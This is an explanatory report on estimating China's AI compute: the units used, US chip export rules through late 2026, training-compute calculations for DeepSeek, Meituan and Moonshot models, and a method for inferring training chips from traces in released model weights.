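# External visibility into Chinese AI training runs and compute stocks

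## What is being measured and why it has to be estimated

AI companies train and run their models on specialised chips, installed by the thousand in data centres. The capacity of these chips is usually called compute. A developer with more compute can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. Since 2022 the United States has used export rules to limit how much China can get. China's total has to be estimated because the Chinese government publishes no usable count of AI chips, Chinese AI companies disclose only part of what they train on, and smugglers hide their shipments. American cloud companies, which rent out chips by the hour, also keep their customer lists private. For *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt to count every chip, the newsletter ChinaTalk asked the four largest what share of their computing serves firms headquartered in China, and none would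 answer.

Outsiders therefore estimate. The results can look more contradictory than they are, because people use "China's compute" for several different things.

### Four quantities

The narrowest quantity is the compute of one training run, meaning all the arithmetic that went into producing one model. It is a total over weeks or months, so a few chips running for a long time can reach the same figure as many chips running briefly. It is also a poor guide to how many chips the developer has, because most of them may be serving users or running experiments during the training run.

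Another quantity to estimate is the number of chips a company controls. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates this for the largest firms worldwide in *AI Chip Owners*. The estimates depend heavily on who is credited with rented chips. When an AI developer rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch AI credits them to the cloud company. By that rule, OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, and a Chinese start-up that trains on a rented cluster would own none. Epoch AI's "China" category covers chips sold to companies based in the country. It does not indicate state ownership, and it excludes smuggled chips.

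A third quantity is the number of chips physically located in China, whoever owns them. It includes lawful imports, smuggled chips and the output of Chinese makers such as Huawei. Export controls affect this number most directly, since they are mostly rules about shipping goods.

The broadest measure counts all the chips that Chinese firms can use, including those they rent in other countries. More than a third of the computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate is abroad, so its total for chips available to Chinese firms is much larger than its total for chips in China. This difference also accounts for an apparent disagreement over China's share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China, while ChinaTalk's estimate is more than an eighth. Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's figure falls to roughly 9%,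 although the two estimates cover somewhat different periods.

Even a simple count of chips needs a date and a rule for which chips qualify. Epoch AI works mainly from chip sellers' reported revenue, which sellers book when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers. Weeks or months can pass before the chips run anything. ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have burnt out. Both practices push an estimate of the stock above the number of chips working on a given day.

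### The units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Researchers give the size of a training run in total FLOP, which exceeds 10^24 for recent large models. The speed of a chip or data centre is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. Chinese officials often give national capacity in EFLOPS, or 10^18 FLOP per second.

That rate is hard to interpret without knowing the number format, because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. A reader of ChinaTalk's estimate pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, but the reader quoted the figure without a format. It equals about 1.6 million H100s if the officials meant 16-bit arithmetic,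 or about 800,000 if they meant 8-bit.

Developers who disclose anything about a training run often give GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, so a thousand chips running for a day use 24,000 GPU-hours. Converting GPU-hours to FLOP requires the type of chip and its utilisation (often written MFU), which is the share of the chip's peak arithmetic that does useful model computation during training. The rest is lost while chips wait for data from memory or other chips, and during restarts after faults. At 40% utilisation, an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic performs about 1.4 × 10^18 useful FLOP in an hour.

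Training compute depends partly on the model's size, measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Many recent Chinese models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. The parameters that process a given token are called active parameters, and they may be a small fraction of the total. The memory needed to hold the model depends on all its parameters, but the arithmetic per token depends on the active ones. Estimating training compute from the total parameter count therefore gives too high a figure, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

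Chip stocks are commonly measured in H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit performance instead. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, is worth about 0.32 H100e and its B200, from 2024, about 2.5, so a count that mixed the two without converting them would be almost meaningless.

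### Where H100e misleads

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, to stay within US export limits on processing power. It has about 15% of the H100's processing power, so a million H20s count as roughly 150,000 H100e. But its memory is faster, at about 4 terabytes per second compared with 3.35 for the H100.

Whether this matters depends on what the chips are used for. In training, a chip processes many tokens together, so it uses each parameter it fetches from memory in many calculations, and arithmetic speed is the limit. In inference, when a model answers a user, it produces tokens one after another, and the chip has to read the active parameters again for each one. Memory speed is then often the limit, and much of the arithmetic capacity goes unused. ChinaTalk judges the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for inference. A national total in H100e that includes many H20s is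 therefore a fair guide to how much training China could do, but it underestimates how many users China could serve.

The conversion hides other differences too. The H800, an earlier Nvidia chip for China, counts as one full H100e because it matches the H100's arithmetic performance, but Nvidia had slowed its links to other chips, and large training runs depend heavily on those links. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.77 H100e based on its published specifications, but outsiders have little independent evidence that the chip and its software perform that well in practice. Smuggled chips count the same as others, even though Nvidia will not service them. ChinaTalk acknowledges most of these problems but uses the unit because it has no better one. That is reasonable as long as the estimate also lists the chips by type, so that readers interested in inference can weight them differently.

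### Which chips China may legally buy

The H800 and the H20 exist because of export rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, and the dates of those rules help to sort lawful chips from smuggled ones. In October 2022, BIS first controlled advanced computing chips as a class, covering those that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, which exchanged data more slowly but kept the same arithmetic speed, and Chinese firms bought both lawfully for about a year. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticizes BIS for treating the speed of the links between chips as a chokepoint when makers could understate it or sell chips with adjustable settings. It adds that BIS underestimated how far a developer could get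 with large numbers of weaker chips.

BIS closed that route on 17 October 2023 by replacing the test of link speed with two others, which took effect that November (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). Both use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 scores about 15,800. According to Export Compliance Daily, a chip needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more, or if it scored at least 1,600 and also had high performance for its area of silicon. Officials expected this density test to catch the A800 and H800. The H20, with a TPP of about 2,400 spread over a large piece of silicon, did not need a licence under either test. The same package required a licence for sales of controlled chips to any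 company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going.

The H20 stayed legal until April 2025. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a securities filing that the government told it on 9 April that exports of the chip now needed a licence, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. Officials had, in effect, started to regulate the qualities that H100e leaves out. In July the Trump administration reversed course, which Fortune (2025) tied to the trade truce with China. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* reports that licences were promised for the H20 and for AMD's similar MI308.

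In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best chip, in exchange for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) estimates that the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formalised the change on 15 January 2026 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). For chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, BIS replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. An exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer as a result, ship no more than half as many units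 to China and Macau as to the United States, and have an independent American laboratory test each shipment. The relaxation applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, so a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of refusal.

Permission to sell H200s to China did not bring quick sales. On 24 February 2026, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By the autumn, three people with knowledge of the matter said the head of BIS had pressed staff to speed up the approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Nvidia's forecast of 17 November, summarised in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue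 $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), assumes no revenue from data-centre compute in China for the following quarter. An analyst who added H200s to China's stock based on the January rule alone would be counting licences that might never lead to sales.

All of these rules governed the sale and shipment of chips. They did not clearly apply when a Chinese firm used the same chips through the cloud, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief on a bill to close the gap. BIS addressed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. That is equivalent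 to about 760 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. Linked data centres count together, and operators already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except those for qualifying American-headquartered buyers. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the Commerce Secretary considers the risk of diversion in those countries higher than normal.

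### Who wants the numbers

American officials and legislators want estimates of China's AI compute so they can judge the export controls. ChinaTalk argues that without a credible figure, the success of the whole policy rests on hunches. But the right figure depends on the rule being judged. A count of chips in China can test the limits on shipments, but it would miss chips that a Chinese company rented in Malaysia in response to those limits. Including them requires an estimate of the chips Chinese firms can use anywhere.

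Forecasters try to predict what Chinese developers will be able to build next. Past training runs show the trend, and the chips a company can bring together for several months limit what it can train next. A national total of chips is less useful because rival companies do not pool theirs.

The numbers would also matter for any future limit on compute, whether in a treaty or national law. A cap on the size of training runs would be a cap on total FLOP, which no outsider can observe directly. Inspectors would have to start from the location and number of chips and estimate how much computation they could have performed. The top of the estimated range would matter more to inspectors than the middle, since one large undeclared cluster could be enough to break the limit.

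No single kind of evidence serves all these purposes.

| Evidence | What it shows most directly | Quantity it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' technical reports | Parameters, tokens, sometimes GPU-hours | One training run |
| Released model weights | Model size, active parameters, number format | One training run |
| Accounts of chip sellers and makers | Chips sold in a period | Chips companies control; chips in China |
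| Customs records | Value of chips and servers crossing a border | Chips in China |
| Procurement records | Orders by named buyers | Chips companies control; chips in China |
| Smuggling prosecutions and press reports | A minimum for diverted chips | Chips in China |
| Satellite images | Size and power supply of a site | Chips in China |
| Leases and cloud contracts | Capacity rented abroad | Chips usable anywhere |
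| Rationing, price rises and delayed models | Demand running ahead of supply | Chips usable anywhere |

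## Calculating training compute from parameters, tokens and GPU-hours

The compute of a single training run is the easiest of these quantities to estimate from outside, because many leading Chinese developers release their models' weights (the trained parameters) and usually a technical report. An analyst can estimate compute from the size of the model and the amount of text it was trained on, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. The two calculations share no inputs, so when a developer discloses enough for both, the analyst can compare the results to check whether the developer's figures are consistent.

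### Counting operations

The calculation from model size is short:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Analysts estimate training compute as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Two of these occur when the model processes the token. Nearly all of a model's parameters are in grids of numbers called matrices, and the model multiplies each active parameter by an incoming number, then adds the result to a running sum. DeepSeek, an AI company based in Hangzhou, counts operations the same way in its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Each sub-network that a token visits has three matrices of h × d numbers, or 3hd parameters, and DeepSeek counts 6hd operations, two for each parameter.

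Those two operations only produce a prediction. The training software then compares the prediction with the real next token and works backwards through the model's layers to correct the parameters. This takes two more rounds of multiplication, each about as large as the first, which brings the total from two operations to six. One round finds how much each layer's inputs contributed to the error, which the software needs to correct the layer before. The other finds how each parameter should change. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the same three multiplications.

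6ND omits most of the compute used for attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. That compute grows with the length of the text. 6ND also omits the compute used to update the parameters, but this matters less because the update happens only once per batch of text. For the larger V4 model, a batch held up to 94.4 million tokens, so the update adds little compute per token.

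### Counting chip time

The other calculation starts from the hardware:

training compute = GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

If a developer does not name its chips, an analyst has to guess which ones it used before looking up their peak speed. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the compute figures in its database of AI models, allows guesses based on the institution and the year, such as that Google used its own chips of the time. This kind of guess is much weaker for a Chinese company under export controls, because the analyst is often trying to find out which chips the company had.

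Developers seldom publish their utilisation either. To estimate what the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent on their final training runs, Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict trillions of tokens of text. The top of that range implies 2.3 times as much compute as the bottom for the same number of GPU-hours.

### DeepSeek-V3

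DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and disclosed the inputs for both calculations, so analysts still use it as their worked example. The newer models below took up to several times as much compute, and their developers have disclosed less about chip time.

V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

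The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. An H800 can perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so at full speed the chips would have performed 9.9 × 10^24 operations in that time. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens needed about 3.3 × 10^24, so utilisation was roughly 33%. The GPU-hours include some work after pre-training, and counting only the 2.664 million hours of pre-training raises the figure to about 35%.

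Either figure is believable for a large cluster, but utilisation depends on which peak speed is used. DeepSeek did most of V3's heavy multiplication in 8-bit numbers, which the H800 handles twice as fast, and against the 8-bit peak its utilisation was only about 17%. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* uses the peak of a slower version of the H800, which gives about 23%. It concludes that DeepSeek's numbers are "if anything high" for a model of this design, meaning that a well-run cluster might have finished sooner than DeepSeek's did.

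The two disclosures are therefore consistent, but this is a fairly weak test of whether they are true. Anyone can count the parameters in the released weights, but the token count and GPU-hours are DeepSeek's own unverified figures. In a second estimate, based on China's demand for compute, ChinaTalk multiplies the disclosed hours by 1.5, arguing that Chinese labs benefit from appearing efficient and appearing to need few chips, though it gives no direct evidence of underreporting. With that adjustment, utilisation would fall to about 22% of the 16-bit peak, which is unremarkable. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as many tokens as it disclosed, it would have reached about 35% of the 8-bit peak, which is high but possible. The comparison would therefore expose a misstatement by a factor of five or ten, but not one of 50%.

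### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek's report also contains the cost estimate that made V3 famous. DeepSeek multiplied its GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

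Post-training is the later phase in which developers turn a predictor of text into a useful assistant. DeepSeek's total cost for V3 is what renting 2,048 chips for about two months would have cost, not a record of what the company paid. Its engineers say the total covers only V3's official training and excludes earlier research and ablations on architectures, algorithms and data. Ablations are experiments that remove or change one part of a design to see whether it helps. The table also has no line for staff or hardware purchases.

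Many news reports nevertheless took the figure for the cost of developing the model. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, calls that reading wrong and puts DeepSeek's spending on hardware over its whole history at well above $500 million. As an example of development work, it cites multi-head latent attention, one of V3's main technical advances, which took a team several months and many GPU-hours. The two sums are compatible because the first covers the use of 2,048 chips for a couple of months, while the second covers the purchase of every chip the company has ever bought, and the number of those chips is disputed.

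### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek again disclosed active parameter and training token counts for its V4 series, released in April 2026. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its training took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or about three times V3's figure. The smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than V3. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V4-Flash still beat the base version of V3.2, a later update of V3, on most benchmarks, so a model's scores are a poor guide to its training compute, even within one company.

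DeepSeek gave V3's GPU-hours, chip count and cost in the introduction to its report, but neither the introduction to *DeepSeek-V4* nor its account of pre-training includes any of these figures. At V3's rate of computation per GPU-hour, V4-Pro would have taken nearly 8 million H800-hours, or about $16 million at $2 an hour. This assumes that DeepSeek used H800s, but traces in the released weights suggest newer Nvidia chips. Without the GPU-hours, outsiders can't repeat for V4 even the weak consistency test that V3 passed.

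### LongCat-2.0

Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, released LongCat-2.0 in mid-2026 and said it had trained the model entirely on Chinese chips. The model card, *LongCat-2.0*, lists 1.6 trillion total parameters, about 48 billion active per token, and more than 35 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than for V4-Pro. The 48 billion figure is an average because the number of active parameters varies with the input. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, reaches the same compute total and gives a range of 33 to 56 billion active parameters.

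Meituan said it used 50,000 chips, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. To check whether that is plausible, Cunningham had to supply most of the hardware figures. Meituan had said that its chips had less memory than an H800, which rules out Huawei's newer models and suggests something like the older Ascend 910B. Cunningham assumed 30% utilisation, which Huawei had reported for a well-tuned run on about 6,000 Ascend chips. After also allowing for time lost to faults and restarts, Cunningham calculated that the run would have taken about 1.7 million accelerator-days (one chip working for one day), or 33 days on the whole cluster.

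These figures imply that each chip did about 7 × 10^13 useful operations per second, roughly a fifth of what DeepSeek got from an H800. That ratio is reasonable for a weaker chip, but it follows from Cunningham's assumptions. The 30% comes from a cluster about an eighth of the size, and larger clusters usually lose more time to communication and breakdowns. Meituan has not disclosed how long the run took, what utilisation it achieved or how much time it lost.

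Comparing reported chip time with compute calculated from parameters and tokens can reveal a probable error in units. The version of the model card that Meituan posted before releasing the weights says pre-training took "millions of accelerator-hours". If it took fewer than 10 million, each of Meituan's chips would have done at least four-fifths as much useful work per second as one of DeepSeek's H800s, which is very hard to believe of a chip in the class of the 910B. Millions of accelerator-days would fit. Cunningham estimates 1.7 million accelerator-days, or about 41 million accelerator-hours, and considers that consistent with Meituan's report on the model.

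### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Kimi K3* (2026), the model's technical report, gives 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active parameters, about twice as many active parameters as V4-Pro. According to Cunningham, Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it trained the model on, so one of the formula's two inputs is missing.

For a short time before the report came out, the active parameter count was missing too. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from the online-education company DeepLearning.AI, estimated it at 50 billion. K3 sends each token through 16 of its 896 sub-networks, and 16/896 of 2.8 trillion is exactly 50 billion. But every token also passes through shared parts of the model, which a calculation from the ratio alone misses. A training compute estimate based on the 50 billion figure would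 have been half the correct size.

The number of tokens is harder to pin down, because the weights do not contain a record of it. Moonshot's earlier models are one guide. It trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025), and then continued training on about 15 trillion more to make the model described in *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Cunningham borrows LongCat's 35 trillion instead. Since K3 needs about 6.2 × 10^11 operations per token, the estimate rises in direct proportion to the assumption:

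| Assumed tokens | Basis | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | Same as Kimi K2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 2.9 |
| 30.5 trillion | Kimi K2 and K2.5 together | 1.9 × 10^25 | 5.8 |
| 35 trillion | Same as LongCat-2.0 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 6.6 |
| 50 trillion | A deliberately high guess | 3.1 × 10^25 | 9.5 |

The lowest row is unlikely because DeepSeek and Meituan both used more than 30 trillion tokens for their 2026 models, and Moonshot would have had little reason to train a much larger model on half as many.

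Cunningham's figure for K3 is 2.4 × 10^25, about a tenth more than the formula gives for the same 35 trillion tokens. The article does not explain the difference. An allowance for attention or a corpus of 38.5 trillion tokens could account for it. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty about the number of tokens.

Despite that uncertainty, K3's pre-training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above that threshold, and people have since used it as shorthand for a frontier model. K3 would have needed about 160 trillion pre-training tokens to reach it, more than four times LongCat's corpus. Some Western commentators still call K3 a frontier-class model. Moonshot also reports that K3 uses compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, through changes to its design, data and training methods. This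 is a further reason not to estimate a model's training compute from how good it is.

### How far off the estimates may be

Epoch AI's *Changelog* says that the confidence label on each entry in its database now stands for a 90% interval, a range that the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The right width for this interval depends mostly on what the developer disclosed. For V3, V4 and LongCat-2.0, where both parameters and tokens are public, the main sources of error are the computation that 6ND leaves out and any misreporting of token counts by the developer. For K3, the range of plausible token counts alone makes the highest estimate nearly twice the lowest. For an estimate from GPU-hours with unknown utilisation, the highest value is at least 2.3 times the lowest, based on Epoch AI's assumed utilisation range.

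The range of an estimate widens quickly when an analyst converts compute into a number of chips. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* is mainly about which chips produced the models, but it also estimates how many each run needed. It divides 6ND by the chip's speed at 35% utilisation and assumes that most runs took two to three months. For V3, this gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. For V4-Pro, its best estimate is 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips, with a range of 750 to 6,000. For K3, it is 2,000 to 3,000, with a range of 1,000 to 8,000. The match with V3 is encouraging, but V3 is the easiest case because DeepSeek disclosed the chip, the tokens and the time. The eightfold range for K3 better indicates how precise the method is when a company doesn't disclose its hardware.

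Chinese chips add further uncertainty because outsiders know less about how reliably they run in large clusters. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips could repeat K3's pre-training in about 49 days, but gives a range of 33 to 146 days depending on utilisation and time lost to failures.

### Compute outside the final run

All these figures describe pre-training, but developers now do a lot of work after it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, each attempt is scored, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes most of the time. Each generated token takes only two operations per active parameter because there is no backward pass, but memory speed often limits generation, so the chips are busy for much longer than the operation count suggests.

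V3's 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training were less than 0.2% of its total, but that share can't be assumed for the models of 2026. GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes how Moonshot trained nine separate teacher models, covering three domains at three levels of reasoning effort, and then merged their skills into one model. For training and testing, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are sealed-off virtual computers where a model can try things out. The sandbox count alone isn't enough to calculate the compute used, which also depends on how much the model wrote in each sandbox. At an average of 20,000 tokens per sandbox, the generation would have added about 1% to K3's pre-training compute (on the 35-trillion-token assumption). At 500,000 tokens, it would have added about a quarter.

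DeepSeek made V4 in a similar way, training separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding before combining them. Using one model to train another also leaves some compute out of the final model's total. In post-training, V3 learned to reason partly from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, but DeepSeek's cost table does not list the training of that R1 model. Similarly, 6ND counts the compute used to train on synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, but not the compute used to generate it.

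Problems during training can also make compute estimates inaccurate. V3's training needed no rollbacks, in which engineers return to an earlier saved state and repeat the work, and Meituan says the same of LongCat-2.0. V4's error rate jumped repeatedly, so DeepSeek built a system that detected each jump, rolled training back a short way and temporarily switched to a slower but steadier method. That method added about 20% to the running time while active, but DeepSeek describes the added time over the whole run as negligible. Within a successful run, these problems therefore probably cause only a small error. That doesn't account for abandoned runs, which companies' technical reports rarely mention.

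Experiments are probably the largest omission. Before a final run, a developer trains many smaller models to choose the architecture, data mix and settings. Cunningham suggests that the final run may account for a fifth or less of a development programme's compute, though this is a rough judgement and the share must vary between companies. If it held for V3, the whole programme would have used at least 14 million H800-hours, worth $28 million at DeepSeek's rental price.

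The difference matters for export controls because a company with only enough chips for a final run could not have worked out what to train. Cunningham estimates that about 27,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete K3's pre-training in 90 days. Developing a model of that size mostly on Chinese hardware would take 50,000 to 100,000 chips of that class for much of a year.

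## Identifying the training hardware from released weights

To convert FLOP into a number of chips, an analyst must know which chip the developer used, and Chinese developers have good reason not to name one that needs a US export licence. On 12 November 2026, Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published a way to infer the chip from a model's released weights. DePue found that the weights of six recent models from four Chinese companies match Blackwell, Nvidia's 2024 generation of chips, while those of earlier models from the same companies match Hopper, the 2022 generation that includes the H100, H800 and H200.

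### How the starting values depend on the chip

Before training begins, developers give every parameter a random-looking starting value. PyTorch, which most developers use to build their models, generates these values with an algorithm called Philox. Developers choose a number called the seed, which determines all of Philox's output, so they can repeat an experiment exactly.

A chip splits this work among many parallel workers called threads. Each thread has its own sequence of numbers, fixed by the seed, and the threads take turns filling positions in the model. With a different number of threads, the sequences stay the same but nearly every number lands somewhere else. In this small example, A2 is the second number in thread A's sequence:

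| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 |
| Four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 |

The two rows agree only in the first three positions.

On a real chip, the number of threads depends on the number of processor cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. For a large enough block of parameters, PyTorch uses 2,048 threads per core, as Owen (2026) explains in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*.

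| Chips | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (SXM version), H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

If a Hopper chip and a Blackwell chip each use the same seed to fill a block of a billion parameters with random values, the values match only in the first 270,336 positions, or about 0.03% of the block.

### What survives training

Training changes most of a model's parameters but leaves some almost exactly at their starting values. A model stores a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Developers usually reserve some tokens that never appear in the training text, so training barely changes the rows for those tokens.

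Other parameters change a lot during training but keep a faint statistical relationship to their initial values. Tong et al. found separate evidence of this in *SeedPrints* (ICLR 2026). In models built like Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, they could tell which seed a model had started from, even after large-scale pre-training and later adaptation. They used this to establish a model's identity. DePue's method recovers the layout as well as the seed.

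A weak correlation is enough because there are so many parameters to compare. Two unrelated lists of n numbers typically have a correlation of about 1/√n by chance. A correlation of 0.01 across 25 million parameters is therefore 50 times the typical chance value, or 50 sigma.

### The search

DePue's search generates the starting values that a given seed and thread count would have produced and compares them with the released weights. The right seed with the wrong thread count puts the right values in the wrong places, so the match fails. The search covered about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout.

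With that many attempts, some wrong combinations will look fairly good by luck. Unemployment Labs expected the best of these to reach about 8 sigma. That is slightly cautious, since the best of 6 trillion draws from a normal distribution would be a little above 7. The strongest match for each of the six Blackwell models was between 49 and 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test in the report reached 20. DePue also set some weights aside during the search and tested the winning combination on them without adjusting it.

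Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation. But a high sigma does not show whether other hardware could have produced the same layout, or what happened to the model afterwards.

The search also requires that the engineers picked a seed within the range searched, because PyTorch accepts about 1.8 × 10^19 seeds, far more than anyone could try this way. Many engineers pick short, memorable numbers, but a model with an unusual seed could carry a clear trace that the search would miss.

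### Checks on real hardware

DePue repeated the initialisation of two of the models on physical chips, and Antipov (2026) reports the results in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab. Standard PyTorch on a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows from DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 of them matched bit for bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. Only 13 rows from Kimi K3 had survived training, and a GB200 reproduced all 13.

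DePue also ran the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their training hardware, and the results matched the disclosures every time. In one of these tests, the method found a 152-core layout for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, the same as for Kimi K3, and Nvidia's technical report names the GB200 for one phase of Nemotron's training. Still, 24 correct answers out of 24 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%, so the track record supports less certainty than the sigma scores suggest.

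The only alternative hardware that Unemployment Labs identified is AMD's MI300X. An operator can restrict that chip to 148 or 152 of its processing units, and DePue confirmed that it then produces the same layouts as Blackwell. But the two makers' chips perform one of the calculations slightly differently. For V4-Flash, DePue found 377 values where this difference should show. The released weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none.

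The same test was inconclusive for the other five models. Unemployment Labs considers it very unlikely that they were trained on AMD chips, because a company would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way for no obvious benefit. Even if they were, it would make little difference to the policy question, since US rules also restrict exports of AMD's MI300X to China.

DePue posted the test code and samples of the weights so that others could repeat part of the work. As of 16 November, Antipov reported no independent confirmation of the full results. Repeating the V4-Flash test on a rented B300 should be fairly cheap, so others would probably find any error in that result before long. Repeating the whole search would take far more computing.

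### Which models match which chips

The four companies appear to have switched to Blackwell at different times during 2026.

| Company | Latest model listed as Hopper | Models matching Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026, B200 or B300); V4-Pro (April 2026, GB200 or GB300) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) and K3.1-Pro (November 2026), both GB200 or GB300 |
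| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026, B200 or B300) |
| Ant Group, a Chinese payments company | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026, GB200 or GB300) |

The six models may come from fewer than six large training runs. K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3, so Moonshot may have made it by giving K3 more post-training. DeepSeek's two models have different layouts, which suggests that the company had access to at least two kinds of Blackwell machine.

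The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba (Qwen), Zhipu (GLM), Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. This is weaker evidence than a Blackwell match, because a model keeps its original trace when a developer continues training it on newer chips. For example, most of Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, released six weeks before K3, comes from weights that Moonshot created on Hopper, but one small added part matches a B200 or B300. Without that part, the weights would have shown no sign of Blackwell. Alibaba or Tencent could likewise be using Blackwell chips to continue training older models, run experiments or serve users.

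A Hopper match also can't show whether a company obtained its chips lawfully. The H800 was legal to sell to China until late 2023 and the H100 was not, but both have 132 cores. V3's weights are therefore as consistent with H100s as with the H800s DeepSeek says it used.

DePue found no Nvidia trace in LongCat-2.0, which Meituan says it trained on Chinese chips. This is consistent with Meituan's account, but different software, an unusual seed or a different way of generating the starting values could also explain the missing trace. The result also doesn't identify the chips Meituan used.

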